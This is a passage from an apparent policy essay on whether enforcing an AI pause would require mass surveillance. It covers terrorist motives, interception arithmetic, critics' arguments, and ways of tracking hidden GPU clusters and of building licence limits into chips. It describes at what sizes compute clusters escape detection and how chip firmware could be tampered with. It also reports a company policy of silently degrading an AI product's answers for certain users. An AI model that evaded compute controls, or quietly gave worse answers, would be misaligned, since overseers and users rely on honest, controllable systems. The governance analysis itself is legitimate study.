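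Most terrorists would have no reason to destroy humanity. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. Torres is more worried about people whose aims do not require human survival, including apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, and killers who want to take as many people as possible with them. Another possible group is negative utilitarians, who hold that morality should minimize suffering. Some versions of that view seem to recommend painless extinction, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

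Even people with very destructive aims want different things. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American who killed people with letter bombs, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it needed a weapon that would leave them alive. The share of people willing to use a weapon therefore depends on what it would do, and presumably shrinks as the weapon becomes more destructive, which partly offsets the higher interception rate that such a weapon requires.

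The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader came to believe it had to bring about the apocalypse. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Aum's biological programme failed, although it was the most extensive one discovered in any non-state group, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used information from insiders to study the programme's difficulties. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed much of the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes to practical skill. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical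 Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters posted to American media and politicians in 2001. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* also stresses how few cases analysts have. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons too, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. But it isn't in Bleek's count, which suggests that it never got as far as Aum did. Its interest in biological weapons also doesn't show that it wanted one that would kill everybody, including its own supporters.

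### Whether one is enough

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because their ambition has far exceeded their capability. They also think a group is currently much more likely to succeed than an individual. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies would lead several people to agree to exterminate humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that today's technology meets the first two premises.

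Defenders of the surveillance argument can accept all of this, because their claim is about a technology that one person could use alone. The scarcity of suitable ideologies would no longer protect against such a technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves describe how biotechnology is becoming easier to use. In 2017, for example, a fairly small company synthesized horsepox, a virus that is harmless to people but related to smallpox. It is also worrying that Aum kept trying after repeated failures, since a similar group with better tools might have succeeded.

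The anthrax letters suggest that limiting how many people are capable of an attack may not be enough to prevent one. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent them, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker came from a small group of people whose employer had reason to vet them carefully. One case cannot establish a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that people with unusual skills and access attempt attacks at the same rate as the general population.

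A catastrophe can also happen by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 percent chance per decade of accidentally setting off a doomsday device. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 percent. Sotos includes incompetence in P for the same reason, and mentions a flu pandemic that made him ill in early 1978, which he attributes to a virus preserved in a laboratory. Laboratory safety rules or having fewer laboratories do the work might prevent such accidents, but searching for malicious people would not.

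### Whether repression creates attackers

Surveillance might increase the share of people willing to cause a catastrophe, which has so far been treated as fixed. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes people, and that gradually expanding surveillance could create a vicious circle in which more control produces more people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a related cycle in which attacks lead to repression, which leads to further attacks.

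A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Aum fits the theory badly because the cult formed in a democracy and turned to violence after its leader failed to win a seat in parliament.

By the formula, surveillance that stops half of all attackers achieves nothing if it also doubles the number of people willing to attack. If it stops 99.9875 percent of attackers, the number willing would have to grow 8,000-fold to cancel the benefit. The objection that repression makes more people willing to attack therefore applies mainly to partial or clumsy surveillance, but a government that built up its surveillance gradually would have to pass through that stage.

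### Whether total monitoring could reach the rate

The police might reach an interception rate of 99.9875 percent even with a rather poor detector, because they may get many chances to catch the same attacker. If preparing an attack takes 90 days and the system has an independent 10 percent chance of detecting the preparations each day, the chance of missing them every day is 0.9^90, or about one in 13,000. That would be low enough to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one.

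The chances of detection probably aren't independent, however, because someone who has found a way to hide the work one day can use it again the next. If 1 percent of the attackers have a method the system cannot detect, 80 out of 8,000 will get through however long they prepare. Sotos writes that it is unknown whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring P to zero. Adding more cameras would make surveillance more pervasive but not necessarily perfect. P does not have to be zero, though. By his formula, if 10,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe and each had an annual probability of seven in 100 million of doing so, civilization would have a median lifespan of 1,000 years.

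It would also be hard to check whether a system had reached the required rate. To be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than one attacker in 8,000, an evaluator would have to watch it stop about 24,000 attempts without missing any. The historical record contains only Bleek's two cases. Governments could stage mock plots to get more data, but the people playing the plotters might not behave like real ones.

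### False alarms

The system would also have to avoid flagging innocent people. Suppose it monitors 8 billion people and correctly clears 99.99 percent of the innocent ones each day (its specificity). It would still flag the other 0.01 percent, or 800,000 people, every day. If each of the 8,000 attackers set off one genuine alarm in a year, there would be about 36,500 false alarms for every genuine one.

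Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. If the police arrested everyone the system flagged, they would reach that number on the first day. To stay within it for a whole year, the system could wrongly flag each person only about once in 10,000 years.

But in Bostrom's panopticon an alarm first goes to an officer, who looks at the video. If each review takes five minutes, about 8,300 officers working eight-hour shifts could review 800,000 alarms a day. That is a small workforce for the whole world, so the number of alarms alone is not a serious objection.

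The hard part is judging the alarms correctly. Each officer would review about 96 alarms per shift and see a genuine one roughly every 380 shifts. Even if the software missed nobody, the officers could wrongly dismiss no more than one genuine alarm in 8,000. They could send the police whenever they were in doubt, but then many more innocent people would get a visit. The system could learn to ignore a biologist who sets off an alarm every day by growing viruses for vaccines, but that would make the biologist's job ideal for an attacker.

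Bostrom imagines a state jailing people on a 1 percent suspicion. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that much suspicion requires quite good evidence. A warning sign would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among other people. If nine in ten plotters showed the sign, at most about one innocent person in 11,000 could show it. Jailing everyone in the world who showed it would then imprison roughly 700,000 innocent people and leave 800 plotters free. If only 10,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe, the same test would wrongly flag about one of them.

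## How critics of an AI pause use the argument

Bostrom left open whether the dangers of surveillance outweigh the dangers it might prevent. Some critics of an AI pause think they do in the case of AI, and conclude that governments should not attempt a lasting pause. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, made this argument in detail in an online debate in September 2023. Six months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months.

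Barnett was worried about an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with leaving developers alone. He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than 25 dollars per hour of work. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose such restrictions.

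### Barnett's argument, premise by premise

Barnett first argues that if most countries stopped developing AI, any country that carried on could become enormously rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this to tax havens, which have survived repeated international attempts to eliminate them because each haven profits from being one, and AI would be far more profitable. He concludes that a lasting pause would need very strong global coordination and probably a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

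A world government would still have to control the people living under it, and how hard that is depends on the cost of training AI. Barnett relied on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A person's first 30 years last about 10^9 seconds, so the brain of a 30-year-old has done about 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thought developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about that much computation, which cost around $1 million in 2023. That price is about right, since an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would need some 700,000 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

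The word "eventually" matters because Google had already used more than 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM in 2022, and PaLM was nowhere near human level. The brain is evidence that a much more efficient way of learning is possible, but we can't infer from it when anyone will find one.

Barnett expected the cost to keep falling for two reasons. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and better algorithms were reducing the amount of computation needed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that the computation required for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty.

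Critics also argue that once somebody has trained a human-level system, anyone who has the parameters can easily copy them. The parameters may even fit on a consumer device, since the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts. One successful violation could therefore end the pause for everybody.

Barnett's last premise was that most algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online, which are harder for a government to find than a chip factory. Stopping that progress would take unprecedented monitoring and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concluded that a global police state was plausibly the only way to keep up a pause for more than a few decades, and he quoted Bostrom's description of the freedom tag to show what such a state might be like.

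Most of the five premises appear here in some form. Falling costs put the technology within many people's reach, the prospect of wealth makes some of them willing, copying makes failures intolerable, and small-scale algorithmic research gets around the chokepoint. But while Bostrom defines failure as the devastation of civilization, Barnett defines it as somebody building advanced AI, which he thought would probably turn out well. He doesn't argue that there is no defence against advanced AI, because he asks only what it would take to keep a pause going.

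He called the conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he did not claim that supporters of a pause want a police state. He also agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he objected that the arguments for expecting a catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real AI systems. So he and the supporters of a long pause disagree largely about how likely the catastrophe is, and better evidence of danger could in principle change his mind.

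### How fast the cost falls

Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its old level. The price would have to halve about three and a half times to return to that level, which would take 7 to 10 years at one halving every two to three years. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed every nine months, the cost of training a given system would return to its original level in about two years.

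The hardware part of this calculation assumes that chips keep improving at their usual rate during the ban. That is doubtful, since only a few companies can make advanced chips, and governments that restricted those companies' output could also restrict their research. One reader of Barnett's essay guessed that a world that still had no advanced AI in 2230 would have prevented it mainly through strong norms and controls on chips and their supply chain, without a global police state.

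Algorithmic progress is the harder problem for a pause. Even if hardware stopped improving, better algorithms that halved the compute needed every nine months would cancel the elevenfold price rise in 2.6 years. That timeline depends heavily on the nine-month figure, and later estimates of the halving time differ widely.

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that better algorithms and hardware together were cutting the cost of a given capability by a factor of about four each year. Barnett's two trends together imply a factor of 3.2 to 3.6.

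Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) complicate this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had credited algorithms with making training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations on small models, added others from the literature, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves efficiency more in larger training runs. A 100-fold gain over 11 years means the computing power needed for training halved every 20 months. If this is right, the people Barnett's police state would have to watch, those with little computing power, have benefited far less from algorithmic progress than the usual figures suggest.

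If a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train when a pause begins, and a small group can raise $1 million, the cost has to fall 1,000-fold, or halve about ten times, before the group can afford it.

| Assumption | Fall in cost per year | Years until the cost is 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress only, halving every 2 to 3 years | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 20 to 30 |
| Hardware, plus algorithms halving every 20 months | 1.9- to 2.1-fold | 9 to 11 |
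| Barnett's two trends | 3.2- to 3.6-fold | 5.5 to 6 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 5 |

All these rates come from years without a pause. If the biggest gains appear only in large training runs, banning those runs should also slow the search for better algorithms.

The most capable systems have meanwhile become more expensive. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that developers get more intelligence by using more computation, data and power in ever larger data centres, so AI is not getting smaller and more widely distributed. This is compatible with Barnett's trend, because the best system can cost more each year while the previous year's best gets cheaper to match. A pause forbids everything above a fixed level of capability, so enforcement depends on the cost of reaching that level, which falls over time. But a pause that begins at the frontier would at first have to restrain only the few organizations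 that can afford to build frontier systems.

### Tyranny, centralization and open models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, had two objections to a global pause. She thought a pause was unlikely, because every country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. States have agreed to ban chemical weapons, but she expected AI to be far more useful to them. She also thought that if the world established a pause, the global institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

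Each objection could be sound, but they weaken each other as reasons not to campaign for a pause. If a global pause is very unlikely, so is the tyranny that would come from enforcing it. Another participant in the debate made roughly this point to Barnett, saying that people and states would almost certainly give up on a pause before they accepted surveillance of Bostrom's kind. Barnett replied that totalitarian government is not far-fetched, since about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That is true, but it doesn't show how likely a pause would be to turn other countries into autocracies.

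Belrose thinks a partial pause in a few Western countries is more likely. She writes that illegal laboratories could remotely use hardware in other countries, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies. Chips would also keep improving. She calculated that they would be at least 16 times faster for the same money after ten years, so AI capabilities might jump suddenly once the pause ended. These problems would result from too little enforcement and could occur without a police state.

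For more on tyranny, Belrose referred her readers to Barnett and to Quintin Pope, another researcher in the debate. Pope's essay supports her less than the referral suggests. He argued that AI development already favours large, rich organizations, partly because capability grows with spending and partly because AI systems are much easier to control than people. A developer can read and edit a model's parameters, rerun an experiment from exactly the same starting point and choose everything the model learns from. He concluded that rich and powerful actors will be able to buy extremely loyal intelligence.

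But Pope said he did not want to use the threat of authoritarianism to argue against all regulation. He thought a pause affecting all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce centralization, because others could catch up, but a pause affecting only half of them would probably increase it. He also thought GPT-4 was plausibly good enough to search a population's messages for dissent, and that the main obstacles were collecting the messages and building the infrastructure to process them. If so, AI progress is already making mass surveillance cheaper, and rejecting a pause would not avoid that danger.

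*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education and research group fast.ai, responds to proposals to license the developers of the most powerful models. Howard claims that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so regulators who insisted on safe models would have to limit the public to restricted services while a few companies kept full access. He argues that if AI became extremely powerful, those companies, and anybody who stole their models, could become more powerful than any state.

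Howard also thought the restrictions would fail. Models are just numbers, which people can copy, and gamers own the same kind of hardware that developers use for training. He said gaming computers had more total capacity than the computers used for AI, and that their owners could connect them over the internet to train a model together. He concluded that the only way to get the compliance regulators wanted was "bombing data centers and global surveillance of all computers". He quoted the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who wrote that policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit proposed monitoring specialized data-centre chips instead, but on Howard's view gamers could still train models on their own computers.

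The existence of all those gaming computers doesn't show that they could train a frontier model. Howard's precedent was Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins fold. Each computer can work on its own piece of that problem for a long time. But computers that train one large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data as they go, and home internet connections are slow.

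Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, mainly by holding them liable for harm. But liability would not deter someone who is willing to die, and catching dangerous uses of open-weight models before they happen would mean watching everyone who had downloaded one. He also suggests that if AI could help someone misuse DNA printers, the printers should be secured, which would avoid this problem. He called this a much smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers.

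Companies can also restrict access without a licensing law. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that let the company silently make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

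### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The investor Peter Thiel restated the full argument in June 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He said that people's default answer to existential risks was world government. For AI, he said this meant global control of computing, with every keystroke logged so that nobody could program a dangerous system, and he wondered whether that would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Like Barnett, he was describing what he thought control would require, not what most of its supporters had asked for. Barnett had given a calculation to show that control would have to go so far, but Thiel gave none.

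In 2026 many more people called for a slowdown, including some inside the industry. Thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, and sponsored a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop companies from building more AI computing power in the United States.

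The Washington Free Beacon's opinion article *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that neither a treaty nor a ban would work. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with stopping others. It adds that hackers can already download capable open-weight models, and that an American halt would let other countries overtake the companies best placed to find and fix security flaws. The article makes Belrose's first objection but not her second, since it doesn't mention surveillance or tyranny.

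Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which argues the other side, similarly describes the counter-argument as the claim that even a feasible pause would not last, because the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other. Some opponents in online discussions bring up tyranny, by which they mean Chinese domination. They expect China to agree to a joint pause, spend it building chip factories, and then cheat and win the race. They fear losing to a rival government, which is a different problem from a citizen training a model at home.

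### Watching citizens or watching rivals

Bostrom classifies the danger much as these opponents do. In a note to the 2019 paper, he gives a race to develop superintelligence as a possible real example of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

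Bostrom illustrates this with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 percent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everybody to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't. Searching the homes of American citizens would not have helped, because nobody in this scenario wants a catastrophe and the danger comes from fear of a rival government.

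Barnett borrows the freedom tag from a different part of Bostrom's theory, the part on Type-1 dangers, where the problem is stopping individuals. The tag would do little about a government that wants to build superintelligence, because the government would run the tag system and could exempt its own scientists. For Type-2a dangers, Bostrom recommends global governance. For nuclear weapons, that could mean ordering every state to dismantle them and inspecting as intrusively as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Governments and laboratories would find this very intrusive, but most households might hardly notice it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise treats a slowdown as a matter of what two rival states can verify about each other.

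Barnett has a good answer to this, arguing that the problem will change. Only governments and very large companies can build a dangerous system while training one costs billions of dollars. If the cost keeps falling, small groups will be able to build one too, and inspecting a few large organizations will no longer be enough. AI becomes a Type-1 vulnerability when there is no adequate defence and a small group can cheaply build a system capable of devastating civilization, or cheaply misuse one that somebody else built. Barnett's argument is about a pause that lasts until AI reaches that point.

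Misuse could come first, because someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one avoids the cost of training. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with an automated hacking program built on an open-weight model. This shows that capable models have spread, but not that AI is already a Type-1 danger, because society can survive such attacks. A pause could still prevent the training of more dangerous models.

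AI that anyone could build would differ from easy nukes in who would be dangerous. Very few people want to destroy a city, but many would like to own a system that does the work of a thousand employees. If such systems might escape control, careless or greedy builders would be as dangerous as malicious ones, and the share of people willing to build one would be far higher than one in a million. But someone who breaks a pause to get rich has to sell something and is probably afraid of prison. The threat of punishment should therefore work better on such people than on the apocalyptic residual, though punishment comes too late if the first system they build causes the catastrophe.

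Public support would also differ. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought its speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The poll is only a rough guide because it asked about pace, not illegal training, but it suggests that police enforcing an AI pause would have much less public support than police looking for people who want to blow up cities.

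### Brief and indefinite pauses

Barnett aimed his argument at indefinite pauses and said he was quite uncertain about brief ones. A brief pause would require much less surveillance. By his figures, the cost of training a given system falls by a little under half in six months. A system that only a handful of companies could afford at the start of a six-month pause would still be too expensive for amateurs at the end, so enforcing the pause would mean watching those companies and a few governments.

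He also worried that a brief pause would become a long one. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power generation for three months, which became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause might likewise continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Ending a long pause would also be frightening, because developers could suddenly use all the hardware that had accumulated during it.

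This worry is hard to reconcile with his premise about coordination. If countries would gain so much from AI that only a world government could hold them back, a temporary pause should be at risk of collapsing early rather than persisting through inertia. Germany could give up nuclear power without fearing that France would use its reactors to dominate Europe. Barnett could reply that a pause might become entrenched in some countries while others ignored it, but that would not be the global pause that requires a world police state.

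Some proposed pauses, such as a ten-year one, would last longer than six months but not indefinitely. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan to build a ten-year pause into computer hardware. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Holliday calls the result a "temporary but durable" stop. It has an intended length, so it isn't indefinite in Barnett's sense.

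The plan would largely stop the hardware progress that Barnett's example depends on, but researchers could keep improving algorithms. Suppose a forbidden training run initially needs 100,000 chips. If better algorithms halve that number every nine months, the run would need only about ten chips after ten years, which someone could keep in a garage. If they halve it every 20 months, the run would still need about 1,600 chips after ten years, enough to fill a small data centre.

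## What enforcing AI limits would have to monitor as the computing power needed falls

The table below lists four rules a government could use to limit AI, and the people it would have to watch to enforce each one. "Weights" means a model's trained parameters.

| Rule | Who could break it | Who must be watched |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a threshold | Anyone with enough chips | Chip makers and data centres |
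| No release of weights | Anyone with access to an unreleased model | Developers and their staff |
| No modification of released models | Anyone with the weights and some computing power | Renters of computing power and, for small changes, owners of good computers |
| No private possession or running | Anyone with a copy | Everyone with a capable computer |

Only a ban on private possession would require anything like the police state that Barnett described. But a ban on training protects people only while nobody has trained a dangerous model. If a company trains one anyway, the government has to keep the weights from getting out, and if they get out, it has to control what people do with their copies. How long a ban on training can hold depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs.

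Modifying a released model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. Large changes still need data-centre chips, so a government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are. A gaming computer can be enough for small changes, and a ban on such changes would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on possessing the model.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

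Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a training run can get before inspectors can no longer enforce a limit on it. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) They start from the principle that inspectors must control any set of chips large enough to break the agreement. This gives the inspectors three jobs:

- Preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that nobody uses a monitored facility for forbidden work.
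- Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities.
- Detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the chips that already exist somewhere else.

They think inspectors could keep control of monitored facilities even if a forbidden run needed few chips. Inspectors can install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to verify the owner's account. If they are still unsure, they can cut the power. Because they check each chip, the checks remain as reliable for smaller forbidden runs, but there are more facilities to check.

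New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. If cruder chips were enough for a dangerous run, secret chip factories might become feasible. But such a factory would still be bigger than the data centres inspectors would by then have to find, so the search for data centres would fail first.

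Finding hidden chips is harder because inspectors don't know which buildings to visit. If they track all new chips successfully, they need to search only once, for the chips sold before the agreement. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million. They treat this as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster (a set of chips working together). This bound is not very reassuring, since a million chips would be enough for several frontier training runs at once.

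### What a site looks like at each size

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so inspectors can look for the power supply or the cooling equipment. Both become less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
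| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses in the United States alone |

The data centre counts are rough. The range for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70 percent confidence interval. Nobody has counted the sites above 1 megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten infer that range from the counts at higher and lower size thresholds.

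A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is recognisable by its cooling. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of tall cooling towers next to a small building is therefore suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

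The researcher Joshua Clymer tested detection directly, with a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. This fits the evidence about cooling, but four sites are very few. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

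Koopmanschap and Barten put the enforcement breaking point, the size below which a measure stops working, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), they write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than that. The breaking point could be higher if owners deliberately hide their sites, because they think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

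They acknowledge that the number rests on only one analysis using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other's work. Most importantly for the surveillance argument, they consider only specialised AI chips and leave consumer graphics cards to later research.

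Satellites stop being useful below roughly 10,000 chips, but a government would not have to start searching homes until the number was far smaller. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million in 2025, so their owner was almost certainly a company, a university or a state, and had bought them from somebody. Investigators can still use sales records, tax inspectors and technicians willing to talk.

### The MIRI draft agreement

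*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a government would do at these smaller sizes. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. It includes a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and the treaty could last for decades.

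The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper threshold is low by recent standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

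Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or networked together, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The owner could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so Scher and colleagues expect the rule to affect very few individuals.

They chose 16 partly because of how long that many chips would take to reach the two thresholds. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with the more usual 16-bit numbers. If it reaches half of its 8-bit maximum in practice, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would then take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit numbers, both times double, to about two weeks and four years.

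A small laboratory could therefore train in secret for a week and reach the size that requires approval. Reaching the prohibited size would take years, during which the treaty would presumably keep everyone else's methods and chips from improving. Scher and colleagues consider a run that long impractical enough.

On the same assumptions, larger hidden clusters would reach 10^24 FLOP much faster:

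- 100 H100s would take 117 days.
- 1,000 would take 12 days.
- 10,000 would take a little over one day.

So a site that satellites can only just detect could finish a prohibited run over a weekend, and inspectors enforcing this threshold would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller. A higher threshold would be much easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. But a higher threshold leaves less margin for error about which models are dangerous, so a more cautious limit requires a more intrusive search.

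Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters of more than 16 would take about two years. The treaty text demands all of them within 120 days, which looks optimistic next to the timetable. To find the smaller clusters, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, payments to people who hand in their chips, sting operations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China, so the sales records would be incomplete.

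Foreign inspectors could also demand to see a suspected site within 24 hours, but at most 20 times a year in each country. That would be enough visits to follow up good tips, but far too few to check thousands of air-conditioned buildings.

The timetable's entry for registering a single H100 is "Never". Governments would make reasonable efforts to notice people buying enough chips to build a new cluster, but would not register every loose chip. The MIRI treaty would be very intrusive for chip makers, dealers and laboratories, but would leave ordinary computer owners alone.

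### Limits built into the chips

Another approach is to make the chips enforce the rules. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes that governments require AI chips to run special firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Owners would then need a licence to use a chip beyond a certain amount. A licensing authority would hold the cryptographic keys, and governments would list every company and data centre that has these chips and get them to install the firmware.

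*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that would count its own operations and stop, or slow down severely, when it had used up its licensed quota. It would need no internet connection, because the owner could load a new licence from a physical device. The paper also discusses "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights so that the model runs only on approved hardware. This would help to enforce a ban on releasing weights, though it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model.

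Licensing firmware might be ready within a year, but a well-resourced owner could tamper with it, and chips that resist tampering would take several years to develop. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could also decline to install the firmware update.

Under a working licence, the authority would learn how much someone computes but nothing about their conversations or movements, so the licence is far less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tag. The proposals cover AI chips in data centres. If a government later required the same firmware in gaming cards, it could switch off a great many home computers. People who make the drift claim worry about this kind of expansion.

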